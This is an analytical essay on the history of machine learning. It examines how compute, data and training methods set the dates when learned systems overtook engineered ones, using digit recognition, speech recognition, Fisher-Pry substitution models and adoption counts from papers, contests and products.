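A rerun of a much older network helps to separate the other inputs. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with fewer than 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from postcodes. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the test digits. In 2022, a programmer rebuilt it on a laptop, where training took about 90 seconds. The original images were lost, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection. He then varied the training methods and the number of images while keeping the network about the same size:

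| Test error | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Modern methods | 1.6% | 1.25% |

The gap between the 5.0% and 4.1% error rates may come from the substitute images or from details he had to guess. A computer 3,000 times faster made little difference by itself. Without any newly collected images, modern methods cut the error by about 60%, mainly through dropout and shifting the training images by a pixel to create new ones. With the old methods, training on nearly seven times as many images cut the error by a third.

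The 1989 workstation could have trained this small network with modern methods in about 12 days, so the missing input was knowledge of how to train it. But the larger image collection needed 100 passes, or about 30 times as much training as the original run, which would have taken the workstation three months. A dataset can exist for years before anyone has enough compute to train on it, and in that case the date depends on compute even though the improvement comes from data.

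Digits are much easier to recognize than photographs, so these proportions don't carry over to AlexNet. But they make it less believable that one input alone set the 2012 date. Graphics processors, labelled photographs and better training methods all arrived within about ten years of one another, and each helped more once the others were available.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) gives hardware a larger role, arguing in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Backpropagation was invented in the 1960s and reinvented twice by 1988, yet researchers did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades after most of their components existed.

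Hooker attributes much of that gap to the processors of the time. An ordinary processor runs instructions largely in sequence and must keep fetching data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which split into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Several specialised AI computers of the 1980s, and the languages AI students had to learn, LISP and Prolog, were suited to logic-based programs instead. Graphics processors, developed for video games and film, happened to be good at matrix multiplication. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

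The argument is convincing about cost. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores, more than almost anyone else could afford, to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

Hardware is less convincing as a full explanation of the delay. If it had been the only thing missing, the 1989 digit reader should have made far fewer mistakes on a modern laptop, but it made nearly as many as before. Slow hardware plausibly also delayed the discovery of better training methods, since the programmer in 2022 could test an idea in minutes, while researchers in 1989 had to wait days. Even a well-designed rerun would then understate what compute contributed, because the "modern methods" in the table are partly a product of fast experiments.

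It is harder to test whether the winning idea was better than its rivals. Hooker cites capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their poor handling of rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. This slowness hinders researchers who try them, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would win on hardware that suited them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A fairer comparison would train capsule and convolutional networks on the same number of examples and ignore how long each took.

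Chess is a partial counterexample. Ordinary processors were too slow for AlphaZero's large network, but NNUE's designer worked around their limits. As a result, the delay in chess was about three years, compared with the three decades Hooker describes.

### How closely progress follows computing power

If compute usually sets the date, progress should closely follow growth in compute. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected performance and compute figures for five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. In the table, "variation explained" is the share of the differences in performance that the line accounts for. The last column shows the results of the same analysis applied to the change from one data point to the next.

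| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 37% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 GDT-TS points | 87% | 95% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

The high figures in the third column do not strongly support compute as the cause, because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo a year while their compute grew by 38% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute took about seven years, and ratings rose by roughly 270 points in that time, whatever the cause. The 242 points in the table are therefore close to what two unrelated trends would have produced.

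Using changes removes much of this problem, and most of the relationships become far weaker. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the share of variation explained by compute falls from 73–92% to less than 8%. Among the fields with plenty of data, the relationship stays strongest in Go, where a tenfold increase in compute still goes with a gain of 209 Elo. The protein result rests on only five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers reviewed reported their compute. For oil, the researchers planned to study four companies but found usable data for only one.

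Thompson and colleagues reply that the test on changes is too strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. They base their causal claim mainly on engineers' own experiments. For example, a weather service can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of one and see whether it improves. These experiments show that compute helps a given method, but not what share of past progress came from compute. The researchers also say that their compute figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use that compute.

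Algorithms tend to improve in occasional steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) examined 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and found an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, counting only those that lowered the worst-case running time. When such steps are spread over decades, fitting a line to steadily growing compute can attribute much of their effect to compute. The chess figures are also weak because they measure compute in positions searched per second. By that measure, AlphaZero used about a thousandth of Stockfish's compute, although its hardware was at least as powerful.

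An analysis in the same study's appendix holds the method fixed, so it comes closer to testing a claim about timing. It uses results from Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that runs on volunteers' computers. The project's developers gave their existing program more compute. On hard proteins, each tenfold increase added 0.003 to a score that appears to run from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points on the usual 100-point scale. The text gives this as 3%, which doesn't match the regression. The five systems behind the 6.7-point figure span about a 100,000-fold range of compute. At Rosetta's rate, that much extra compute would have added 1.5 points, compared with the 20 or so that AlphaFold2 gained on hard targets in 2020.

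## Recognising a hybrid phase: speech recognition

For three years Stockfish combined a neural network with a hand-written formula. When a hybrid like this leads a field, its developers would like to know whether the engineered part will soon disappear or last for decades. Speech recognition is a good field in which to look for signs, because recognisers had separate parts that researchers replaced a few at a time.

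### The parts of a classical recogniser

A classical recogniser searches for the word sequence W that gives the highest value of

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words explain the recording, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. Six parts do the work:

| Part | Job | Source of its knowledge in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | Reduce each short slice of sound to a few dozen numbers | Formulas written by hand |
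| Gaussian mixtures | Score how well a slice fits each stage of a speech sound | Fitted to recordings |
| Hidden Markov model | Let sounds last for different lengths of time | States chosen by hand, probabilities usually fitted |
| Pronunciation dictionary | Spell each word in phonemes, the basic sounds of a language | Written by hand |
| Language model | Estimate how likely a word is after the previous ones | Counted from text |
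| Decoder | Search for the best-scoring word sequence | Search procedure written by hand |

Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) use the word "knife" as an example in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*. The dictionary spells it with three phonemes, n, ay and f. The hidden Markov model typically gives each phoneme three states in a fixed order, so the word has nine. If the speaker takes 0.3 seconds to say it and the system takes a slice of audio every 10 milliseconds, the model has to match 30 slices to those nine states. At each slice the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it spends longer in each state when the speaker is slow. The Gaussian mixtures, which are sets of overlapping bell curves, score how well each slice fits each state.

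Suppose the recording fits "night" three times as well as "knife", but the previous words were "a carving". If "knife" is 50 times as likely as "night" after those words, it is about 17 times as likely overall.

The bell curves were fitted to data by an algorithm that alternates between estimating which state produced each slice and refitting the curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call this algorithm, then nearly four decades old, the biggest single advance in the field. The classical recogniser was therefore already partly learned, and the deep network's first success was against another fitted model. The engineered knowledge was mainly in the features, the dictionary and the chain of states.

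### A deep network replaces the Gaussian mixtures

Earlier neural recognisers had lost to Gaussian mixtures after researchers found better ways to train the mixtures, according to Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*. Deep networks began to do well in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. These networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The network reads a slice of audio together with its neighbours, often 11 slices in all, and outputs a probability for each state.

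The network outputs the probability of each state given the sound, but the hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. The program therefore divides each output by how common that state is in the training data. For example, the network might give silence a probability of 0.5 and one state of "f" a probability of 0.1. If silence fills 25% of the training slices and that state fills 1%, the scores are 2 for silence and 10 for "f", so "f" is the better match despite its lower probability.

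The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate: the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. On recorded phone calls, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut it from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues collected this and other results:

| Test | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
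|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (RT03S Fisher) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Phone calls (Hub5'00 Switchboard) | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (far more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% |

The reduction in errors ranged from 7% on broadcast news to about a third on phone calls. A Gaussian system needed 2,000 hours of speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over the recording to reach an error rate of 18.6% on the Fisher calls. The network's depth mattered more than its number of parameters. A network with one hidden layer and 43.6 million parameters had an error rate of 29.4% on those calls, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Giving it neighbouring slices of audio lowered that to 25.7%, and spreading about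 the same number of parameters over seven layers lowered it to 19.6%.

The new recogniser still depended on the old one for training. A Gaussian system first had to label every slice of the training recordings with a state. Hinton and colleagues report that a more accurate Gaussian system led to a more accurate network.

Some hand-engineering lost its value immediately, though. The last step in computing the usual features made them nearly independent of one another, because simple bell curves handle correlated features badly, a problem networks don't have. On TIMIT, the best network without that step got 20.7% of phonemes wrong, against 22.4% for the best one with it. Correcting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract also helped deep networks less than shallow ones, presumably because the lower layers learned something similar.

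### Training one network from sound to text

Researchers next tried to train a single network to turn sound directly into letters or fragments of words. But a transcript doesn't show when the speaker said each letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, handles this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible timings. At each slice of sound, the network outputs either a letter or a blank. The program merges adjacent repeats of a letter, then deletes the blanks, so "s – – e e – e e – –" becomes "see".

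If a recording has three slices and the transcript "a", and the network gives "a" and the blank a probability of one half each in every slice, there are eight equally likely outputs. Six reduce to "a": "a – –", "– a –", "– – a", "a a –", "– a a" and "a a a". The other two are three blanks, which give nothing, and "a – a", which gives "aa". The transcript's probability is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, and training adjusts the network to raise it.

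CTC picks each symbol without using the others it has picked. The transducer, which Graves proposed in 2012, adds a network that takes the text produced so far as input, and it can transcribe while someone is still speaking. Attention models, which came from machine translation, use the whole recording for each piece of text, so in their basic form they have to wait for the speaker to finish. All three are called end-to-end models, and they need no pronunciation dictionary or separate hidden Markov model.

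### How long the hybrids stayed ahead

In speech research, "hybrid" usually means a neural network combined with a hidden Markov model. These hybrids beat end-to-end models for several years. *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (2018) compares the two kinds of model, each trained on 300 hours of phone calls. On the easier half of the test, the hybrid, with a separate language model, had an error rate of 8.3%, and the end-to-end attention model had 13.1%. But attention models had error rates of 32.8% in 2016 and 23.1% in 2017, so the gap was closing fast.

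A year later, Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, tuned both kinds of system on recordings of audiobooks. They also trained a basic version of each on about a tenth of the data:

| Training speech | Hybrid, clean test | Attention, clean test | Hybrid, harder test | Attention, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5.8% | 14.7% | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| 960 hours | 4.4% | 4.8% | 10.0% | 15.4% |

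The attention model gained much more from the extra speech. With hours of speech in place of compute, the crossing formula gives a crossover at about 1,200 hours on the clean test and 15,000 on the harder one. These are rough guesses, because each line is drawn through only two points and only the hybrid had a separate language model.

With the best settings and language models for both, the hybrid's error rate was 2.3% on the clean test and 5.0% on the harder one. The attention model's was 2.8% and 9.3% in the paper's results table, but 3.2% and 9.9% in its text. An attention model trained with SpecAugment, a 2019 technique that hides parts of the training recordings, came closer to the hybrid, with 2.5% and 5.8%.

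The hybrids' lead ended in 2020. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report error rates of 1.8% and 3.7% for the best end-to-end systems on the same two tests, compared with 2.3% and 4.9% for the best hybrids. They cite similar results from two October 2020 papers that combined SpecAugment with new network designs. Better training had made the estimate of 15,000 hours far too high, as it had the early estimates for machine translation.

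Two companies reported the same change on their own data that year. Google's phone recogniser had already beaten a conventional CTC-based model in several categories (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018, *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices*), but it trailed the company's server system when it had to respond quickly. By March 2020 an improved version had an error rate of 6.1% on voice searches, against 6.6% for the server system, and it finished slightly sooner after the user stopped talking. It took up 0.18 gigabytes (Sainath, He and colleagues, 2020, *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...*), whereas the server system had a language model of 80 gigabytes.

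The result was closer at Microsoft, where Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained transducers on 65,000 hours of speech for *Developing RNN-T Models Surpassing High-Performance Hybrid Models with Customization Capability*. One transducer had an error rate of 9.05%, against 9.34% for the company's best hybrid, and a shorter delay. Much of the improvement came from word timings, which conventional recognisers are good at providing. A mid-sized transducer had an error rate of 10.55% when it started training from random values and 9.33% when its first stage of training used word timings.

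The lead date for end-to-end recognition is therefore 2020, nine years after the deep network's success on phone calls. Many companies took longer to switch. In *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Li (2021) found that a large proportion of commercial systems were still hybrids, even though end-to-end models led most benchmarks. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) says the same of most commercial services, but it relies on Li's review and so isn't independent evidence that hybrids were still common in 2024.

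### Recognisers in 2026

By March 2026 hidden Markov hybrids had disappeared from the main public comparison of open models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, since updated) classifies the open systems by architecture and has no category for them. Twelve of the 86 systems are proprietary, and their designs are mostly unknown. The leader, Cohere Labs Transcribe, has an average word error rate of 5.42% across the English tests of short recordings.

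Large training sets have also changed what developers start from. About a third of the open models build on Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser trained on a large multilingual collection that covers up to 99 languages. Six of the ten most accurate systems use a large language model to produce the transcript. Early end-to-end models had dropped the separate language model, so these systems reintroduce knowledge from written text, now inside a learned network.

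People still design much of speech recognition by hand. The most common kind of open model is built around the Conformer, which adds convolution to a transformer to pick up local patterns in the sound. Developers also choose how to cut long recordings into pieces. Even the scoring depends on hand-written rules, which turn "zero" into "0", standardise spelling and delete filler words before errors are counted.

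### Tests for a passing hybrid

If an engineered part contributes less as compute and data grow, that is one sign it will disappear. On the clean audiobook test, the attention model made 2.5 times as many errors as the hybrid when trained on 100 hours of speech, but only 9% more when trained on 960 hours. *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (2020) similarly reports that pooling training recordings from different settings improved end-to-end systems on individual settings but did not improve hybrids. In molecular force fields, by contrast, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute, which suggests that built-in symmetry will last.

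Whether a pronunciation dictionary is still worth using depends on how much transcribed speech the user can get. Prabhavalkar and colleagues find that end-to-end models do very well when training speech is abundant but scale poorly to languages with little of it. A dictionary that is obsolete for English could still be useful for a language with 20 hours of transcribed recordings.

A second test is to remove the part and measure how the system's performance changes. Developers need to retrain the system and give it other sources of the same knowledge, otherwise they measure only how well the rest had adapted to the part. Google's conventional recogniser had a dictionary of 764,000 words. A model without it, trained mostly on American speech, did worse than the conventional system on four of six foreign accents. Sainath and colleagues then added recordings from eight other English-speaking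 countries, which made up for most of what the dictionary had contributed. On Indian English, the error rate fell from 24.7% to 17.8%, against 23.9% for the conventional system. They describe the new model as better on all six accents, but their figures show a tie for Kenya and a slight loss for South Africa (14.8% against 14.3%).

Separate language models had another advantage that seemed harder to replace. A company entering a new field may have plenty of relevant text but no recordings, and in a hybrid it can swap in a new language model. Li and colleagues converted such text into about 1,500 hours of artificial speech, added noise, and trained part of their transducer on the result. This lowered the error in the new field from 14.75% to 13.69%. Using a separate language model to choose among the transducer's transcripts lowered it only to 14.51%.

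A third test is whether the engineered part provides a guarantee or a speed that learning doesn't. CTC and transducers are built to transcribe words in the order they were spoken, while an attention model has to learn that order. On the 2026 leaderboard, the most accurate model transcribes speech 525 times faster than real time. A transducer from NVIDIA is 3,390 times faster than real time with an error of 6.05%, and a CTC model is 6,400 times faster with an error of 8.96%. Someone with a million hours of recordings may accept a few more errors for that speed.

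The source of a speed advantage matters. Li attributed the survival of commercial hybrids to their strength in live transcription, response time and adaptation, which developers had spent decades optimising. Rival systems can match that kind of advantage through similar work, as Google's did. Fixing the order of the output, by contrast, reduces the work a system has to do. Attention models also benefit from a fixed order. Li notes that most developers train them jointly with CTC, which helps them line up sound and text.

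### Is the label only hindsight?

A sceptic could object that every recogniser mixes learned and engineered parts, so historians can call any period a "hybrid phase" once they know what followed. The boundary between hybrid and end-to-end systems is blurred. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight meanings of "end-to-end", and many systems described that way meet only some of them. They also note that CTC and transducers can be seen as hidden Markov models with a particular arrangement of states. On that view, researchers removed the dictionary and the separate training stages but kept a version of the Markov model.

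The term "hybrid" dates from the period itself. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) traces hybrid systems to the 1990s, and a 1993 book by Bourlard and Morgan had "A Hybrid Approach" in its title. But the term didn't indicate how long the combination would last, and hybrid systems were still winning benchmarks 26 years after the book.

Asking about one part at a time is more useful than labelling the whole recogniser, because no single label could have predicted that the leading systems would drop the dictionary but keep the assumption that text follows the order of the sound. The tests above also need a working alternative. In 2012 nobody could measure how much worse a large recogniser would perform without the hidden Markov model, because no end-to-end system was close enough for a fair comparison. By 2019 the audiobook results at 100 and 960 hours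 showed the hybrid's advantage shrinking, about a year before it lost the lead.

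## Measuring how fast a field switched: papers, contest entries and deployed products

Hybrid speech recognisers lost their lead in 2020, but a year later Li still found them in a large proportion of commercial systems. People may take months or decades to switch to a better method. Researchers can measure that delay by counting papers, contest entries or products, and the three counts can give quite different delays for the same change.

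### The substitution model

In 1971 Fisher and Pry published a simple model of how one industrial product replaces another. If f is the new product's share of use and the old one has the rest, then

f / (1 − f) = exp(k(t − t0))

The left side is the ratio of new to old. It equals 1 at time t0, when each product has half the market, and it grows by the same factor, e^k, every year. The new product's share, f, follows an S-shaped curve because it rises by k × f × (1 − f) per year, which is small when almost no one or almost everyone has adopted the product. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, describes adoption as a contagion between people who have adopted a product and people who might.

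The **takeover time** is the time the new product needs to go from 10% to 90%. The ratio is 1/9 at the start and 9 at the end, so it has to grow 81-fold:

takeover time = ln(81) / k = 4.39 / k

Suppose a learned method grows from 10% of a field in 2014 to 90% in 2017. The takeover time is three years, so the growth rate k is about 1.46 a year and the ratio of new to old grows 4.3-fold each year. Under the logistic model, the share is 32% in 2015 and 68% in 2016, and the halfway point falls between those years.

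Fisher and Pry fitted 17 industrial substitutions this way. These are some of the results, as listed by Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*:

| Substitution | Takeover time | Halfway year |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 years | 1956 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 years | 1907 |
| Plastic for other hulls in pleasure boats | 20 years | 1966 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 years | 1946 |
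| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 years | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 years | 1968 |

The ratio of new to old should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it did so closely in most of the 17 cases. The main exception was rubber, because of the push for synthetic rubber during the Second World War. The model doesn't depend on market size, which makes it convenient for research fields where the number of papers keeps growing.

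The halfway year for plastic cars was a forecast, and most cars still have metal bodies. Early data are a poor guide to the rest of the curve. The model predicts roughly exponential growth at first, as *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) notes, and an exponential start doesn't show where the growth will stop. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) argues that determining the timescale from a fitted curve requires data from beyond its midpoint. Even if the new method is sure to reach 100%, small errors in early shares can greatly change the estimated takeover time. Shares of 1% one year and 4% the next imply a takeover time of 3.1 years, but if the first share was really 2%, the takeover time is 6.2 years.

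A short takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the technology was improving fast. Fisher and Pry warned that the speed of a substitution "is not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance", in a passage quoted by *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (2018). They thought it measured how unequal the two competitors were. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) adds that a fitted time constant is hard to interpret without knowing the preferences of the people choosing between the technologies.

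### Counting papers

For image recognition, the best count of this kind is in *Citations Are Late* by Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026). They used keywords to select 19,243 papers on relevant topics from 35,265 computer-vision papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2010 and 2019. The share using hand-crafted features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from 0% to about 79%.

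The endpoints set an upper limit on the takeover time. A share that rounds to 0% could be as high as 0.5%, so the ratio of new to old grew at least 7,000-fold in nine years, from at most 0.5/45 to about 79/1. If the change followed the model throughout, k was at least 0.99 a year and the takeover took at most about 4.5 years. The takeover was probably faster, because AlexNet appeared only at the end of 2012. If the 2010 shares had held until 2012, the same calculation would give 3.5 years. A proper fit would require yearly shares.

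Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also studied language papers, where one learned method replaced another. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, fell from 43% of the selected papers in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%. The same calculation gives a takeover time of at most 4.1 years, so these figures are no evidence that researchers give up hand-written knowledge more slowly than an older network.

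A language model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled each paper from its title and abstract. It recorded the type of method, whether the paper relied on the older approach, whether it disputed that approach, and whether it reported limitations of it. Its instructions were to use no outside knowledge and to quote the words that supported each judgement. It also had to classify techniques by their purpose, so a recurrent network with some attention added still counted as recurrent. Classifying by purpose mattered because the word "transformer" appeared in only about a quarter of the language papers that had moved away from recurrence.

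Two people then labelled about 100 language abstracts without seeing the model's answers. Where both thought a paper was relevant, they agreed 92% of the time on whether it relied on recurrence. A panel of language models matched the final human labels on 88% of the relevant papers, but on only 74% when the task included deciding which papers were relevant. Nobody repeated the human check for vision, so the evidence there is that two language models mostly gave the same labels.

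The selection of papers is also a weakness, since a hand check of 50 language papers that had passed the keyword filter found that only 72% belonged there. Irrelevant papers can lower the shares of both methods, so their ratio is probably more reliable than either share. A larger limitation is that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues chose both cases because they already knew a shift had happened, so the two successes can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

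### Why citations missed both changes

Citations show which work other researchers build on, but measuring a switch with them takes longer than with abstracts. The usual index of disruption measures whether later papers cite a given paper instead of the work that came before it. It needs five years of later papers, so nobody could calculate it for AlexNet until the end of 2017, or for the 2017 transformer paper until 2022.

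Waiting didn't help much either, as three versions of the index stayed near zero throughout the change in language research. BERT, one of the most influential early transformers, scored −0.06. The transformer paper had no usable score because its citations were split across several database records.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues report that their signal detected the arrival of transformers 25 quarters before the citation index could have. Twenty of those quarters are the index's five-year wait. The other five put the detection in early 2016, before the transformer paper existed. But the signal that crossed the threshold was the share of papers relying on recurrent networks, which had risen from a baseline of about 20% to about 60%. Somebody watching at the time would have seen recurrent networks becoming more popular, and could have recognised the peak only after the decline began. In vision,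 the earliest signal came one quarter after AlexNet. Abstracts therefore show a change sooner than citations do, but there is little evidence here that they can predict one.

### Counting contest entries

The switch looks much faster in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet's 2012 results list six teams in the classification task, and only AlexNet's used a neural network. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 18 teams. At least 14 of them used convolutional networks, and two others probably did. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the whole contest drew 36 teams in 2014 and that almost all of them used convolutional networks.

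The share of teams using neural networks rose from one in six to 14 in 18 within a year, which gives a takeover time of about a year and a half. That estimate is sensitive to small changes, because a second neural team in 2012 would have raised it to 2.3 years. Both figures are still well below the limit of 4.5 years for papers.

Three of the 14 teams entered hybrids, and the old features still helped two of them. A team from Singapore had an error of 15.0% with networks alone, 22.4% with its traditional system and 14.0% with the two combined. Oxford's error was 17.7% with its network, 23.1% with its hand-designed system and 15.2% with both. Some of this gain may come from averaging two different systems, which usually reduces error regardless of the features they use. IBM's hybrid only lowered its error from 20.8% to 20.7%.

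Two teams that entered in both 2012 and 2013 show how much switching could lower error. Tokyo's team, the 2012 runner-up, kept its hand-designed features and went from 26.2% to 24.4%. Amsterdam's team switched to convolutional networks and went from 29.6% to 14.3%. But a network from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Orange Labs had an error of 25.2%, worse than Tokyo's result with hand-designed features.

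Switching also took little time and equipment. Several teams trained their networks on a single graphics card in seven to ten days. Researchers at Berkeley entered an open copy of AlexNet, partly to promote it, and its 19.2% error was lower than that of any entry without a network. Industrial substitutions are slower because an established technology can grow only as fast as its own earnings allow, a constraint Peterka builds into his derivation of the model. A steelmaker, for example, had to finance a new furnace.

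The translation contests at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) took a little longer to switch. They had one purely neural entry in 2015, neural systems won most language pairs in 2016, and nearly all entries were neural in 2017.

### Converts and newcomers

A field can switch methods even if few of its researchers do. At ImageNet in 2013, most of the new method's share came from new entrants. Only three of the 18 classification teams came from groups that had entered that task the year before, and one of those, Tokyo's, didn't switch.

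Research on speech and language also grew largely through newcomers. *NLP4NLP+5* (Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 85,000 papers from 34 conferences and journals. The number of people publishing in a year doubled from 6,562 in 2015 to 13,299 in 2020. The proportion who were publishing in any of these venues for the first time fell to 32% by 2011, then rose to 43% by 2020. If a field doubles in size and every newcomer uses the new method, that method reaches half the field even if none of the original researchers adopts it.

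Established researchers had some reason to continue with similar work. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the decade before 2013. They scored how closely each person's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After AlexNet, ten more points of similarity were associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. People who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly. These are correlations, and the citation difference is small, but they suggest that paper counts might lag behind counts of contest entries because researchers can keep publishing with an older method long after it has stopped winning contests.

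### Product launches

Google used a deep network for voice search in 2012, a year after Seide and colleagues' result on phone calls. In September 2016 it began using a neural system in Google Translate, at first only from Chinese to English, and in November extended it to eight languages. In March 2019 it released an end-to-end speech recogniser for dictation on its Pixel phones.

| Change | Learned method takes the lead | Most contest entries use it | First major Google product |
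|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for classifying images | 2012 | 2013 | not compared |
| Deep networks in place of Gaussian mixtures in speech | 2011 | not compared | 2012 |
| Neural translation | 2016 | 2017 | 2016 |
| End-to-end speech recognition | 2020 | not compared | 2019 |

Deployed products can switch before most contest entries do, so the order is not always papers, contests, products. Google Translate began switching to neural translation about a year before nearly all the WMT entries were neural. Google had its own data and hardware and needed only one system that worked, whereas the contest drew many separate teams.

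End-to-end speech recognition reached phones before it led the main benchmarks, because a small model mattered more on a phone than a slightly lower error rate. Google's server recogniser was far too large to fit on a phone. Companies wait to put a method in products until it is reliable and needs few enough computing resources, and sometimes a new method needs fewer than the old one from the start.

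### What each count exaggerates

Papers overstate how completely a field has moved, because researchers write about what is new. An engineer who still uses an old method successfully has little reason to publish about it. Bao and colleagues found that the topics of ICML and NeurIPS papers moved steadily closer to those of ICLR, a conference founded in 2013 for deep learning.

*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026), a study of 4.9 million papers from all the sciences, shows the effect of fashion more clearly. Convolutional networks' share of the papers levels off and then declines after 2021, yet Smith and colleagues showed in 2023 that these networks could still match transformers when trained with similar compute. Part of the decline may also be arithmetic, since the many papers about ChatGPT lower every other method's share.

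The same study gives reason not to treat computer science as typical. Deep learning began its steep rise across the sciences only after 2015, about three years after AlexNet, and the share of linear and logistic regression has fallen since 2016. From 1990 to 2025, logistic regression appeared in 11% of the papers and deep learning in 4%. Méndez Isla and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for the names of methods, so they would miss a routine regression mentioned only in the methods section. Counts like theirs probably understate how much old methods are still used.

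New methods seem to drive much of this movement. In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied statistical tests for causation to a large archive of NLP papers and identified tasks and methods as the main drivers of research topics, followed by datasets. Datasets may still determine when breakthroughs happen, because a dataset could make a method work and the method could then attract the papers.

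Contest entries make a field's switch look faster than it is, because entrants compete on accuracy and can ignore most other constraints. In 2013 Amsterdam's team also entered a version that ran entirely on an iPhone 5s, at two images a second. Its error was 16.6%, against 14.3% for the main entry. On an iPhone 4 each image took ten seconds, which few users would have tolerated. Contests also attract people who want to try the winning method but whose employers may not use it for years.

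Counting product launches overstates the speed of a switch in another way, because companies announce new methods but rarely announce when they retire the old ones. Google Translate's first neural release translated only one language into one other. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for three years after adopting a neural network, and weather services still run physics-based models alongside learned ones.

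## Judging an unfinished crossover: weather forecasting

Learned weather models already beat physics-based ones on most average scores, but the crossover is unfinished, so judging it requires assessing each part of the forecasting system separately.

### From observations to a forecast

Physics-based models have been the main tools of forecasting since the 1950s, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Observations from stations, aircraft and satellites have gaps and errors, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines them with a short forecast to produce this estimate, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result the analysis.

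Suppose the short forecast gives a temperature of 20 °C for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives (20/1 + 23/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4), or 20.6 °C. The real procedure combines forecasts and observations in a similar way for the whole globe at once.

The model then divides the atmosphere into grid cells and applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to each cell, one short time step after another. Suppose a wind of 10 metres a second blows into a cell from one 30 kilometres to the west that is 3 degrees colder. In ten minutes the air travels 6 kilometres, a fifth of the distance, so the first cell cools by about 0.6 degrees. Clouds and gusts smaller than a cell need approximate formulas, and a physics model is an engineered method because scientists write and tune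 these formulas.

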